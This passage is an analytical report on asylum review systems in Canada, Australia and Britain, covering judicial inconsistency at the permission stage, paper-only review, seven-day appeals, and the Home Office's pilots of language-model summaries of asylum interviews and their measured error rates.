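To see how the second ruling helps, suppose that Judges A and B each receive 1,000 applications, assigned at random, and each grant permission to 140. At the hearings, 70 of Judge A's claimants win, but only 50 of Judge B's. Hearing judges are more likely to allow strong cases than weak ones, so Judge A must have picked stronger applications. Judge A was better at sorting applications but no stricter, since both judges granted the same number. In the real data, among judges who granted permission in about 15 per cent of cases, the share of chosen claimants who went on to win ranged from 38 to 48 per cent, after Norris adjusted for the severity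 of the second judge and for small numbers.

Norris measured the consistency of the judges at the hearings by comparing their decisions according to which judge had granted permission. The judge who granted permission in 70 per cent of cases let through many weak applications along with the strong ones, while stricter judges passed on a stronger mix. A hearing judge who can tell strong cases from weak ones should allow noticeably more of the cases from strict colleagues, while one who cannot will allow about the same share from strict and lenient colleagues. But a hearing judge may depart from colleagues' views for a good reason, such as something that came out at the hearing, so Norris concentrated on the permission stage.

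These comparisons work only between judges with similar approval rates. To compare all the judges and quantify their errors, Norris had to assume specific statistical distributions for the errors and for case strength. He also used the day of the week and time of day of each decision, which affected approval rates but seemed unrelated to case strength. His main results barely changed when he left the timing out, but they still depend on the assumed distributions.

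### How often equally severe judges disagreed

At the permission stage, the typical judge's errors in assessing applications varied slightly more than the strength of the applications (a standard deviation of 1.08, compared with 1). Such a judge could therefore easily mistake a strong application for a weak one, or the reverse.

Norris estimated that two judges with nearly the same permission rate would disagree on 13.2 per cent of all applications. Judges refused most applications, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two judges who each granted 14 per cent at random would disagree in only about 24 per cent of cases (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). In a later version of the work, *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, Norris (2018) again put the disagreement at about 13 per cent and described it as roughly halfway between perfect consistency and flipping coins.

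On average, an equally severe colleague would have refused 58 per cent of the applications that judges granted. These figures assume that judges make their mistakes independently of one another. Without that assumption, the estimated disagreement between judges could be as low as 3.6 per cent of applications.

Differences in severity between judges mattered less than inconsistency in each judge's own decisions. Two judges picked without regard to their permission rates would disagree about 23 per cent of applications. Norris calculated that if every judge had been perfectly consistent but kept their current permission rate, differences in severity alone would have produced disagreement in at least 8 per cent. If the court persuaded all its judges to grant the same share of applications, much of the disagreement would therefore remain, but the court's published statistics would no longer show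 it.

### How many more claimants would have won at a hearing

Norris estimates that 19.4 per cent of the applications would have succeeded if every one had gone to a hearing. Only 6 per cent succeeded. By that estimate, 11,400 cases would have succeeded from 1995 to 2012, rather than 3,700.

Norris describes these figures as shares of the Board's refusals, but his data cover only people who filed a complete application that the government opposed. They leave out the roughly 35 per cent of refused claimants who never applied and those who missed a filing deadline. If 65 per cent applied and 6 per cent of them won, the court overturned no more than about 4 per cent of refusals.

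The record of the judge who let most applications through gives some support to the higher estimate without relying on the full model. After adjustments for the court office, the period and the second judge, this judge granted permission in 67 per cent of cases, and 27 per cent of those claimants won. So 18 per cent of all the judge's applications succeeded, three times the court's average. One judge is a small sample, but applications were assigned to that judge by chance.

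The gap between 6 and 19.4 per cent arose mainly because the judges allowed very few hearings, and much less because they picked the wrong applications. If they had held the same number of hearings but given them all to the strongest applicants, the overall success rate would have risen only to between 8 and 9 per cent.

Even very strong applications often failed. According to the model, an application stronger than 95 per cent of the others had a 62 per cent chance of getting permission and, if it did, a 66 per cent chance of winning at the hearing, so its chance of passing both stages was 41 per cent.

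The 19.4 per cent figure is not the share of these claimants who were refugees, because a successful claimant only gets a new decision, which may be another refusal. Some of the extra winners would also have had weak cases and been lucky with the second judge, since even the median application would have had about a 12 per cent chance at a hearing. Norris also points out that judges might decide cases differently if they had to hear seven times as many.

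### Experience, workload and how Canada chose its judges

Judges became more consistent with practice. Norris estimated how often an equally severe colleague would refuse an application that a judge had granted, if all the judges had the same experience:

| Experience of all judges | Granted applications that an equally severe colleague would refuse |
|---|---|
| Less than one year | 74% |
| After one year | 54% |
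| After five years | 45% |
| After ten years | 30% |

Workload had the opposite effect. A 10 per cent rise in a judge's monthly permission cases reduced consistency by about 2 per cent, and this effect came entirely from judges with less than five years on the court. The evidence that experienced judges handled heavier workloads better is only suggestive, because the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

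A change in how the government chose judges also seems to have helped. Before 1988, the justice minister could choose almost freely and often rewarded party supporters. The reform set up committees to rate candidates, with the minister's representatives in the minority. The minister could then appoint only candidates whom a committee recommended, about 40 per cent of the total. Norris estimates that equally severe judges would disagree on about 18 per cent of applications if all had joined before the reform, and on about 7 per cent if all had joined after it. The size of this effect is uncertain, because it was clear only after he adjusted for the earlier judges' greater experience, and other things about the court's recruits may have changed too.

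Norris also tested whether judges disagreed because they held different views of the law. If they did, judges who shared a view should have agreed with each other unusually often. He found no pairs of judges who did, which suggests that most errors came from misreading a case. Most judges' estimated errors were smaller at the hearing stage, probably because they took more time and usually had to write out their reasons. If so, the court could make permission decisions more reliable by giving judges fewer files a day and requiring a few sentences of explanation.

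Rehaag proposed that the same judge should decide both stages. Suppose an application would convince half of the judges, and each would take the same view of it twice. It would have a 25 per cent chance of passing both stages with two different judges, but a 50 per cent chance with one. The drawback is that nobody else would check a judge who was wrongly convinced. Norris found that judges who happened to get the same case twice tended to repeat their errors. Rehaag also suggested that permission judges should ask whether any of their colleagues might find the case arguable, which would let more cases through without changing the law. His preferred solution was for Parliament to abolish or reform the permission stage.

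### Badly prepared applications

Some arguable cases fail because a lawyer presents them badly. Liew and colleagues read 50 files from the period of Rehaag's first study, choosing them to match the court's overall permission rate. Judges had granted permission in 8 and refused it in 42. The researchers, all experienced in refugee law, considered whether each decision was right:

| Researchers' view of the permission decision | Files |
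|---|---|
| Justified, permission granted | 8 |
| Justified, permission refused | 7 |
| Wrong, permission refused | 13 |
| Refused, perhaps because of poor representation | 22 |

The last group of files showed signs that the Board had made a mistake, but the application gave the judge little chance of seeing it. Across all 50 files, 21 sworn statements failed to reconstruct the Board's record properly. Many lawyers argued that their client deserved protection, when they needed to show what the Board had done wrong. The researchers suspected that people who were not qualified lawyers had secretly drafted six of the written arguments. One claimant whose lawyer seemed to have served her badly was a Chechen woman who had suffered domestic violence and been raped in police custody. The Board had refused her only because she lacked identity documents.

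Liew and colleagues calculated that good representation might have raised the permission rate in their sample from 16 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. They warned against generalising from so few files. Their judgments were subjective, and only one researcher read each file, apart from one test case. The researchers also knew how each case had ended, which may have influenced their judgments. One of them checked ten refused applications from 2016 and found that five were still badly prepared.

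Poor legal work helps explain why so few applications succeeded, but it is unlikely to explain the differences between judges, because cases were assigned by chance and each judge received a similar share of bad applications. Norris's model treats a true claim in a hopeless application as weak, because judges see only the application. His estimate of how many people would win at a hearing therefore leaves out those who would have won with a better lawyer. US appeals have a related problem, since people without lawyers seldom appeal.

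### The court's case for limiting hearings

The permission stage exists because the court cannot hear everyone. According to the 1991 ruling that Liew and colleagues quote, it was meant to stop a flood of applications, many of them without merit and made only to delay removal. That concern is reasonable when applying delays removal for most people. Canada's government made a similar argument in answering a complaint recorded in the Atlas of Torture, a database on the prevention of torture. The court had granted permission in 685 of 5,496 refugee cases in 2013, or 12.5 per cent, and the government said this reflected how the court focused its limited resources, not a lack of vigilance.

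Rationing justifies limiting the number of hearings, but it doesn't justify leaving who gets one to chance. Norris calculated that, by changing which judges it assigned to which stage, the court could have cut its refugee workload by about 18 per cent and still approved as many claimants with equally strong cases, or approved 19 per cent more claimants with the same workload.

Mactavish argued that some inconsistency is unavoidable because judging is "an art, not a science" and judges must be independent. She also noted that a court reviewing reasonableness can properly uphold opposite decisions. Her example was a group of Tamil asylum seekers who reached Canada on two ships, the Ocean Lady and the Sun Sea. Many argued that the publicity would make Sri Lanka's government suspect them of links to the Tamil Tigers, an armed separatist group. Some Board members accepted this argument and others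 rejected it. Because the evidence about Sri Lanka was mixed, a judge could find either conclusion reasonable.

Because the court accepts any reasonable answer, it seldom settles disagreements within the Board. Between 2006 and 2010, individual Board members' grant rates ranged from 16 to 82 per cent, even leaving out the highest and lowest tenth. Specialisation accounts for some of that range, but the court will leave much of the rest in place. Mactavish's argument explains less about the permission stage, where judges with a similar mix of cases all apply the same low test.

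### Who could not use the new appeal

In December 2012, the Board opened its Refugee Appeal Division, which hears merits appeals. But the law excluded several groups, which Liew and colleagues list:

- people who had claimed asylum under an exception to the agreement that normally sends claimants back to the United States
- people whom the government had designated as part of a mass arrival, such as a ship
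- people whose claims the Board had found manifestly unfounded or without any credible basis
- people who had abandoned or withdrawn their claims
- people whose claims had reached the Board before the new division opened.

The law also excluded people from countries the government had designated as generally safe, until the Federal Court struck down that rule in 2015.

Rehaag (2013) pointed out in *Thursday Thinkpiece* that the Board member who refused a claim could also block an appeal to the new division by declaring that the claim had no credible basis. Members who rarely granted asylum were more likely to make this finding, so the people with the most reason to want a second opinion were the least likely to get one. One member who granted no claims between 2008 and 2010 made such findings much more often than his colleagues.

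Those people could still apply to the Federal Court, but Norris notes that if the Board had found their claim to be without merit, the government could remove them before the court ruled. A single finding could take away both the merits appeal and the protection from removal. There is a case for quickly rejecting obviously invented claims, but a second Board member could confirm the finding before it had these effects.

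Access to the new division did not remove luck either. Rehaag told a parliamentary committee that in 2017 one of the division's members allowed 8 per cent of appeals and another allowed 61 per cent (openparliament.ca). These figures don't adjust for differences between the cases, which may explain some of the gap.

A law passed in 2026 goes further than the earlier exclusions by making people ineligible to claim asylum if they waited more than a year after arriving in Canada. They can instead ask for an assessment of whether removal would put them in danger, and can challenge the result only in the Federal Court. The government has told about 30,000 claimants by letter that their claims may be invalid (The Canadian Press, *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*, 2026). Constitutional challenges to the law have reached the Federal Court.

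### Five times as many cases

These claimants will join a much longer queue. Before the pandemic, the Federal Court received about 6,000 immigration cases a year. The Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that in May 2025 the chief justice projected 32,000 for that year, with no additional judges. The court received just over 28,000. It now expects that it may receive more than 30,000 in 2026, CTV News (2026) reported.

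Most of the new cases concern refused visas, study permits and work permits, or excessive waits for an answer, rather than asylum. But the same judges, of whom there are about 44, also hear refugees' cases. An immigration lawyer told CTV News that a decision on permission used to take one to three months and now takes six to twelve. The court has also cut the standard length of some immigration hearings from 90 minutes to 45. In June 2026, it extended the deadline for applicants to file their full application from 45 to 90 days (Khan, 2026, *Federal Court notes ‘historic backlog’ in update to immigration case guidelines*). That will help people who need time to find a lawyer or gather documents. The heavier caseload will probably make newer judges less consistent, if Norris is right about workload.

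In October 2024, the court began a pilot for study permit cases in which a judge could decide both permission and the challenge itself from the file, without a hearing, if the parties agreed. This resembles Rehaag's proposal for a single judge, but it also removes the hearing. The court paused the pilot for evaluation in 2025, when judges were dismissing about 90 per cent of cases at the permission stage, according to the committee's minutes.

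### Visa refusals prepared with Chinook

Immigration lawyers blame part of the surge on the way the immigration department now processes visa applications. To work through many files quickly, its officers use Chinook, an Excel-based program that displays applicants' information in a simplified form. According to government documents, Chinook does not use artificial intelligence or recommend decisions. The department does use AI elsewhere, for example to sort applications and write summaries for officers.

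Lawyers told The Canadian Press that refusals now contain standard phrases and little sign that anyone has read the evidence. One described an officer refusing a woman a visitor visa because her family ties in Canada suggested she would overstay. Her partner was Canadian, but her children, relatives and friends were all in the Philippines. The department replied that trained officers make every refusal after a full review, and that the rise in court cases may simply reflect a record number of decisions. To test this, researchers would need to know whether refused applicants have become more likely to sue, and to win, since officers began using Chinook.

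The Canadian Bar Association has a simpler explanation for the extra cases. The department does not give its reasons for some decisions, so thousands of people apply to the court just to find out why it refused them and what they need to contest.

An applicant cannot win just by showing that an officer used Chinook. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a challenge to a refused work permit, a Federal Court judge found that an officer had made the decision, even though software had helped assemble the material. The judge ruled that the court should ask whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any role artificial intelligence had played.

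Under this approach, applicants do not have to prove how the software works. The woman from the Philippines could compare the refusal with her own application. The approach is less helpful when the officer's reasons sound plausible but the program's display left something out, because the applicant and the judge might never learn what the officer saw.

When an applicant wins, the application goes back to the department that refused it. Andrew Koltun, an immigration lawyer in Ontario, represented an Afghan refugee whose application an officer had refused without looking at all of the evidence. The court overturned the refusal, but the second decision repeated the original reasons word for word, including the error. Koltun's client went back to the Federal Court, and more than a year and a half later, the court had not scheduled a hearing.

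## Australia's Fast Track: review on the papers without a hearing

In the US and Canada, many wrongly refused people never get a full review because they do not appeal in time or cannot get permission. Australia's Fast Track procedure, which ended in 2024, covered one group of asylum seekers. The government automatically sent most of their refusals to a second decision-maker, so applicants could not lose their review by missing a deadline. But the reviewer normally worked from the file without speaking to the applicant.

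Fast Track mainly covered people who had arrived by boat without a visa between August 2012 and January 2014. The Coalition, then in opposition, proposed it before the 2013 election to clear a backlog, and took the idea from Britain's Detained Fast Track. The original plan allowed 14 days for the first decision, 14 for the review and 21 for removal, according to UNSW's *‘Fast Track’ Refugee Status Determination* (2022). The law Parliament passed in 2014 was quite different, but it kept the idea of a rapid review and created the Immigration Assessment Authority (IAA) to conduct it.

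Each year from 2009–10 to 2012–13, earlier reviewers overturned between 66 and 88 per cent of the immigration department's refusals of people who came by boat. The IAA upheld a far larger share. The department may have become more accurate, or the applicants may have had weaker claims, but the IAA's reviewers also had much less information.

### An automatic review of an unchanged file

The department gave the IAA the material the first official had used. The applicant could submit a statement of up to five pages. A reviewer could consider new information only in exceptional circumstances, and only if the applicant could not have provided it earlier or it was credible personal information that might have changed the first decision.

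According to the government's explanatory notes on the law, a rapid deterioration in the applicant's home country or evidence of significant torture and trauma might count as exceptional, for example, but a general misunderstanding of Australia's procedures would not. Yet people who misunderstand the procedure are especially likely to leave out something important, and 41 per cent of applicants had no lawyer or migration agent to warn them.

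Other asylum seekers, most of whom had arrived on a valid visa, got a full merits appeal at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, with a hearing and a chance to present new evidence. An IAA reviewer could only uphold the refusal or send the case back to the department.

Some Fast Track applicants did not even get the paper review. The law excluded people who had supplied a bogus document without a reasonable explanation, and people whose claims the minister considered manifestly unfounded. As in Canada, a finding against the applicant at the first stage could therefore take away the appeal.

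In one Iranian man's case, much depended on a short conversation between the department and a church minister. The man said he had converted to Christianity and regularly attended a church in Melbourne, and he agreed that the department could contact its minister. The minister's answers suggested that the man had overstated his attendance. In April 2016, an official refused his claim, finding that he had gone to church to strengthen his case. The IAA upheld the refusal without contacting the man, and declined to consider letters of support from members of the congregation because it saw no exceptional circumstances.

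The applicant may have been lying, he may have had a good explanation, or the congregation may have known him better than the minister did, but the reviewer never asked. In 2018, Australia's High Court ruled that the IAA had not acted unreasonably by failing to consider getting new information. But the court confirmed that IAA decisions had to be reasonable, and judges later struck down a number of them.

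### What 10,000 decisions show about interviews

IAA reviewers occasionally interviewed applicants or accepted new information. *Data-driven lessons from Australia's failed Fast Track process* (Bridle and Ghezelbash, 2025) analysed 10,000 IAA decisions, nearly all of those made up to May 2022. Applicants whom a reviewer invited to an interview were 6.7 times more likely to succeed than the others. Those whose new information the reviewer accepted were 2.5 times more likely to succeed, and those with a representative were twice as likely.

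These multiples probably refer to odds. Bridle and Ghezelbash do not specify, but the Kaldor Centre Data Lab, where both work, had earlier used logistic regression, which produces odds ratios, to study the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. It then described an odds ratio of 3.2 as a "chance of success" 3.2 times higher. The distinction matters most for interviews. Suppose that an applicant without the advantage in question had a 10 per cent chance of winning:

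| Advantage | Chance of winning if the multiple refers to odds | Chance of winning if it refers to probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Interview (6.7) | 43% | 67% |
| New information (2.5) | 22% | 25% |
| Representative (2) | 18% | 20% |

Either way, interviewed applicants won much more often, but the interviews may not have caused the difference. Reviewers chose whom to interview, and they had more reason to question an applicant whose refusal they already doubted. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 files, doubt the refusal in 100 of them and interview those applicants. If 40 of the 100 win, along with 54 of the other 900, the success rates are 40 and 6 per cent. The first rate is 6.7 times the second, even if no interview changed a reviewer's mind.

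The same problem affects new information, because reviewers were more likely to admit evidence that looked important. Representatives may also have chosen stronger cases, as lawyers in the US do.

A better test would compare reviewers who often held interviews with those who rarely did. If cases were assigned at random and the reviewers who often held interviews sent more cases back overall, the interviews would be a likely reason, although those reviewers might also have been more generous in other ways. Better still, the IAA could have interviewed a random sample of applicants.

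Bridle and Ghezelbash also found that IAA applicants won less often than tribunal applicants from the same countries. This could be because hearings expose mistakes, but people from the same country can have very different claims, and most tribunal applicants had come to Australia on a visa. The tribunal also saw only people who applied for review, while the IAA received refused cases automatically, including those of people who might not have applied under the ordinary system. If those people tended to have weak claims, IAA applicants would have won less often even if its reviewers were just as good at finding errors.

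### Three months at the IAA, then years in court

Court outcomes are stronger evidence that something was wrong. Applicants challenged 83 per cent of the IAA decisions that they could take to court, and 37 per cent of the challenges succeeded. UNSW's *Can asylum processing be fast and fair?* (2024) gives 37 per cent as the share of all Fast Track decisions that courts overturned, but Bridle and Ghezelbash's figures imply about 31 per cent (0.83 × 0.37). That is still far higher than in Canada, where the Federal Court, which gave few applicants a hearing, overturned no more than about 4 per cent of refusals.

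Many people may have sued to delay their removal, but that would not explain why so many won, because hopeless cases would have lowered the success rate.

As in Canada, a win normally led only to another decision, here by the IAA. Some of the legal errors may also have come from the restrictions, because a tribunal that accepts all relevant evidence has no rule about exceptional circumstances to misapply.

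The IAA's median review took three months, while the tribunal took more than twice as long. But a court challenge could take between 1.5 and 3.5 years. Suppose hearing an applicant in person adds four months to a review and a court case lasts 30 months. Skipping the hearing then saves time overall only if it sends fewer than about 13 extra people in every 100 to court (4 ÷ 30). Bridle and Ghezelbash conclude that the extra litigation cancelled out the time the IAA saved.

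They go further and argue that limiting applicants' rights inevitably backfires, but Australia's own history makes that doubtful. In the early 1990s, the government created a refugee tribunal with oral hearings and predicted that this would cut the share of decisions that people took to court from 20 to 5 per cent. Instead, court applications rose steadily through the decade (Ghezelbash, Crock and colleagues, 2026, *Sensible Tactics or Missed Opportunity?*). A hearing may make a refusal easier to defend in court without making the applicant less likely to challenge it.

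Britain, which has not abolished hearings, has recently moved a backlog of asylum cases from first decisions to appeals. The number of asylum seekers waiting for a first decision fell from just under 125,000 to about 64,000 between 2024 and 2025, but the number waiting for an appeal doubled to nearly 70,000, according to the Migration Observatory's *Asylum hotel numbers remain high as asylum processing cuts one backlog*. Officials were making more decisions and refusing a larger share of claims. Figures on the speed of first decisions alone would not show the growth in the appeals backlog.

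### The case for speed, and what replaced the IAA

Successive Australian governments have argued that strict procedures make decisions quicker and more certain. They do face pressure from the number of cases. By June 2024, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had a backlog of more than 63,000 cases, and migration cases made up 86 per cent of its workload.

Paper review is also sensible for some cases. A hearing about whether an applicant is telling the truth adds little if her claim would fail even if everything she said were true. Requiring people to present all their evidence at the start stops them from adding to a story after they learn why it failed. The IAA's mistake was to use paper review when the dispute was about credibility.

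The Labor government abolished the IAA in October 2024, when it replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal. Asylum seekers now have a right to an oral hearing and a fresh decision at the new tribunal, but they have to apply for it. The government also kept shorter, inflexible deadlines and a separate code of procedure for migration and asylum cases. Applicants can therefore again lose their review by filing late, which could not happen under Fast Track because cases were referred automatically.

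The government defended the separate code as efficient. Ghezelbash and colleagues found no evidence in 43 years of court challenges that such codes had reduced the number of challenges or helped the government win them. They accept that their figures cannot prove the codes ineffective, since wars, migration patterns and other laws changed too, but they argue that the government should have to justify treating these applicants differently.

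The new tribunal has inherited much of the problem. In April 2025, at least 43,308 asylum applications were waiting there and another 28,691 at the department, according to UNSW (2025). The process can often take more than ten years for people who go through the tribunal and then the courts. Bridle and Ghezelbash report that more than 8,000 people whom Australia refused under Fast Track were still in limbo in May 2025.

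### Britain's seven-day appeals

Britain's Detained Fast Track, which began in 2003, did give people a hearing. It also funded lawyers and was meant to exclude children, torture victims and other vulnerable people. Its main restriction was time. The Home Office detained asylum seekers whose claims it thought it could decide quickly, and if it refused them, their appeals followed much tighter deadlines than usual. The Court of Appeal (2015) set out the differences:

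| Stage | Fast track | Ordinary appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant files an appeal | 2 working days | 14 days |
| Home Office supplies its documents | 2 working days | 28 days |
| Tribunal holds the hearing | 3 working days later, if possible | No fixed limit |
| Tribunal gives its decision | 2 working days | No fixed limit |
| Applicant seeks permission for a further appeal | 3 working days | 14 days |

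The hearing normally took place within seven working days of the refusal. In that time, a lawyer might have to take instructions from a detained client, prepare a statement, translate documents, find and get funding for an expert, and apply for bail. A barrister who could not visit earlier had to meet the client on the day of the hearing, through a glass screen in a shared room. Guards brought clients to court only about 45 minutes before the hearing.

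Few of these appeals succeeded. The UK government's *Fast Track Asylum Disposals and Outcomes* gives the results for men held at Harmondsworth, near Heathrow, from April 2013 to March 2014. For comparison, the last row shows all British asylum appeals in 2013, taken from a parliamentary answer by the minister James Brokenshire (*Asylum*, 2014). Both sets of totals include withdrawn appeals.

| Appeals | Concluded | Allowed | Success rate |
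|---|---|---|---|
| Harmondsworth, with a representative | 659 | 111 | 17% |
| Harmondsworth, without one | 411 | 4 | 1% |
| Harmondsworth, total | 1,070 | 115 | 11% |
| All asylum appeals, 2013 | 8,325 | 2,078 | 25% |

The gap between 11 and 25 per cent does not prove that the short deadlines made people lose, because the Home Office had picked these cases for looking easy to decide, and more of them may have been weak. Legal aid also depended partly on the strength of the case, which would explain some of the difference between people with and without representatives. The tribunal upheld 86 per cent of fast-track asylum refusals in October 2013, compared with 74 per cent overall, according to the UK government's *Percentage of decisions upheld before the first-tier tribunal for October 2013* (2014). But the figure was 95 per cent for cases defended by the Home Office's Leeds office, where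 nobody had to appeal within two days. One month's figures from a single office may be unusual.

The chief inspector reported in the UK government's *A thematic inspection of Detained Fast Track* (2012) that the tribunal had upheld 93 per cent of refusals. As with the US Board, the low reversal rate does not show that the first decisions were sound, especially since applicants had so little time to challenge them.

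### Why the courts struck down the deadlines

The charity Detention Action challenged the appeal rules, and England's High Court (2015) found them unlawful in June 2015. Ministers suspended the fast track on 2 July, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal on 29 July (Detention Action, *Further defeat for government over Fast Track asylum process*, 2015).

The committee that wrote the rules initially wanted to abolish the separate timetable, and everyone it consulted except the Home Office agreed. It kept the timetable with minor changes after the Lord Chancellor raised the possibility of overruling the committee. One argument for keeping the timetable was that judges postponed only 23 per cent of hearings, so the other 77 per cent were going ahead successfully. Mr Justice Nicol rejected this argument in the High Court. Applicants had to show that they needed more time, and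 they might have failed because seven working days were too few to prepare that request as well as the appeal.

The government's best defence was that judges had to move a case to the ordinary timetable if they could not decide it justly under the short one. The Court of Appeal found three weaknesses in this safeguard, including that a lawyer who had not had time to look for evidence could seldom say whether it existed, and that judges would be reluctant to postpone a hearing once everyone had arrived.

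The third weakness put applicants in a difficult position. They could effectively ask for more time only at the hearing itself, and to do so they had to point out the gaps in their own evidence. If the judge refused, they then had to argue that they should win despite those gaps, so a more persuasive request for a postponement did more damage to the appeal.

Nicol also objected that the Home Office, one side in the dispute, could impose these disadvantages on the other. The Court of Appeal did not need that argument, because it thought the deadlines would make a fair hearing impossible in a significant number of cases, whoever chose them. It accepted that deciding claims quickly was a legitimate aim for the government, and said that many fast-track appeals succeeded. It left the choice of new deadlines to the rule-makers and Parliament.

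The judges could reach this conclusion without knowing how many refusals were wrong. They looked at what an applicant had to do, how much time she had to do it, and whether anyone could extend that time. An outsider could examine an automated decision system the same way before any error statistics exist.

### What a reviewer can find in a file

An official can wrongly refuse a claim by reasoning badly from an accurate file, or by reasoning well from a file that is false or incomplete. A careful reader of the file can find the first kind of mistake, but finding the second usually requires information from outside it.

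Suppose that in 40 of 100 wrong refusals the official overlooked or misread something in the file, and in the other 60 the file omitted or misrecorded an important fact. A perfect reader who sees only the file would correct about 40. More time, better training and greater independence would not help with most of the other 60, because a file with a missing or wrong fact can still be entirely consistent. A judge who then reviews the case for legal error would usually miss them too, so the 37 per cent success rate in the courts is weak evidence of how common such mistakes were.

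The same limit applies to a human reviewer who sees only a program's translation or summary. If that text leaves out a threat, the reviewer will probably agree with a refusal based on it. The agreement adds little assurance because both decisions rest on the same mistake. An agency could truthfully say that qualified, conscientious people had checked every case, even if they had corrected hardly any errors of this kind.

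Reviewers who see only the file can also err in an applicant's favour. Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board has used a policy called File Review to accept some claims without a hearing. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Accepting Asylum Claims Without a Hearing* argues for ending it, partly because questioning people in person helps to test credibility and detect fraud. Fast Track's critics share the institute's view that someone should question the applicant, although they worry about claims being wrongly refused rather than wrongly accepted.

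A reviewer can consider more than the file without holding a full hearing in every case. She could have the original recording and documents, put her main doubts to the applicant before upholding a refusal, and accept an answer that contains new facts. In the Iranian man's case, that might have meant one letter asking about the church attendance and permission to read the congregation's replies.

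## UK asylum interviews summarised by a language model

Since April 2026, caseworkers at Britain's Home Office have used interview summaries written by a language model, the kind of software behind AI chatbots, to help them decide asylum claims. They must still read the full transcript, so they can catch a mistake in the summary before it leads to a wrong decision. Whether a mistake affects the decision depends largely on how closely they read the transcript and whether anyone else can notice the mistake.

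### From the interview to the decision

A caseworker interviews the applicant, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool extracts information from the transcript into a short document. The caseworker uses this document to learn or remember what the case is about, then considers the evidence and writes the decision.

The second tool, Asylum Policy Search, has been available to all caseworkers since July 2025. It works like a chatbot. A caseworker might ask whether the police in a country protect women from violent relatives, and the tool finds and summarises the relevant parts of the Home Office's notes on that country. Caseworkers use it before the interview and when writing the decision, and are also supposed to open the full note.

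The government has said only that the summaries come from a large language model. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group in October 2026, identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o. That model dates from 2024, so a newer one might make fewer mistakes.

Both tools write new text, whereas an ordinary search function would show the caseworker the applicant's own words. A summary can therefore include something the applicant never said, or leave out something that mattered. It also cannot supply answers to questions the interviewer failed to ask. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the borders inspector, Tuckett (2026), reported that some officials had asked applicants to limit their answers and had not explored important facts properly. Most officials he surveyed thought the two-hour target for interviews was too short.

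Omissions are less dangerous when the caseworker who conducts the interview also makes the decision, because they may remember what the summary left out. Their memory will fade, though, if the decision takes months. In the same survey, 73 per cent of officials said their unit always or often used this "interview-decide" model.

### What the pilots measured

The Home Office tested the tools in 2024 and published the results in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Each pilot compared caseworkers who had the tool with others who did not:

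| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60 in the first phase, 45 in the second | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes were a 32 per cent saving, which implies that caseworkers took about 49 minutes to review a transcript with a summary and about 72 without one. In the survey after the first phase, 77 per cent of respondents said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information.

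The summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved less time as a result, presumably because they had to search the transcript to check anything.

Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists read all of them and removed the 9 per cent they considered inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 26 users who replied to the survey, 23 per cent, probably about six people, were still not fully confident in the summaries they received. For the policy tool, 79 per cent of respondents were confident that its answers represented the country notes accurately, and 5 per cent were not.

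### Why the pilots could not show that decisions were unaffected

The Home Office concluded that the summaries had not affected the quality of decisions. Its main evidence was a "dip-sample", in which reviewers checked some decisions from each group. A similar share passed in both groups, and the reviewers did not attribute any failures to the tool.

The Home Office did not publish how many decisions the reviewers checked or how it chose them. Even a check of every logged case could have missed a serious effect. In the Home Office's routine checks in the year to October 2025, reviewers judged 6 per cent of decisions to be both unsatisfactory and wrong. If the summaries raised that rate to 9 per cent, reviewers would expect to find about 6 wrong decisions among the 95 cases without the tool and about 30 among the 334 with it. Chance alone could easily produce that difference in rates. But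 the Home Office decided roughly 135,000 claims in 2025, going by the totals in AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a European database on asylum systems. At that volume, a rise of 3 percentage points would mean about 4,000 more wrong decisions a year, some of them wrong grants.

A reviewer may also not realise that a summary caused an error. If a summary left out an arrest and the caseworker then overlooked it, the reviewer would probably record that the caseworker had missed an important fact. The reviewers were not very reliable. Tuckett found that only 38 per cent of technical specialists' assessments of decisions were scored as satisfactory when senior caseworkers checked them.

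The rest of the evidence came from the Home Office's interviews with 11 caseworkers, none of whom thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. They may have been right, but like the Canadian claimants who had to explain their own behaviour, they may not have known what influenced them. For example, a caseworker who didn't notice that a summary had left something out could not report that the omission misled her. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small, that the offices taking part were not representative and that self-reports can be inaccurate. It recommended a full evaluation after the rollout.

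Caseworkers in the pilot received only summaries that a specialist had already approved, so the pilot tested the tool and the specialist's check together. If the check was later dropped, the finding about decision quality would not apply to the system now in use, even if the pilot had been large enough to establish it.

### Checks since April 2026

In April 2026, an MP asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, replied that caseworkers had to read all the evidence and that the department regularly checked the quality of interviews and decisions. He did not mention any check on summaries before caseworkers used them.

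Specialists have checked some summaries since the rollout. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, by the newsletter writer Illingworth (2026), reconstructs the results from the department's replies to freedom of information requests. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed, 45 (22 per cent) failed, and the other 19 are unexplained. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, by the immigration law service EIN, gives the same failure rate, taken from Open Rights Group's full report.

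Summaries that failed the first review, or that a specialist flagged, went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. If only those 30 count as faulty, they make up 15 per cent of the original 203 summaries. If the 203 were a random sample, the true rate would probably be between 17 and 28 per cent based on the first review, or between 11 and 20 per cent based on the second. But neither Illingworth nor EIN reports how the specialists chose the summaries. The true rate would be lower if they chose summaries that had already attracted complaints, and higher if they chose short, simple interviews.

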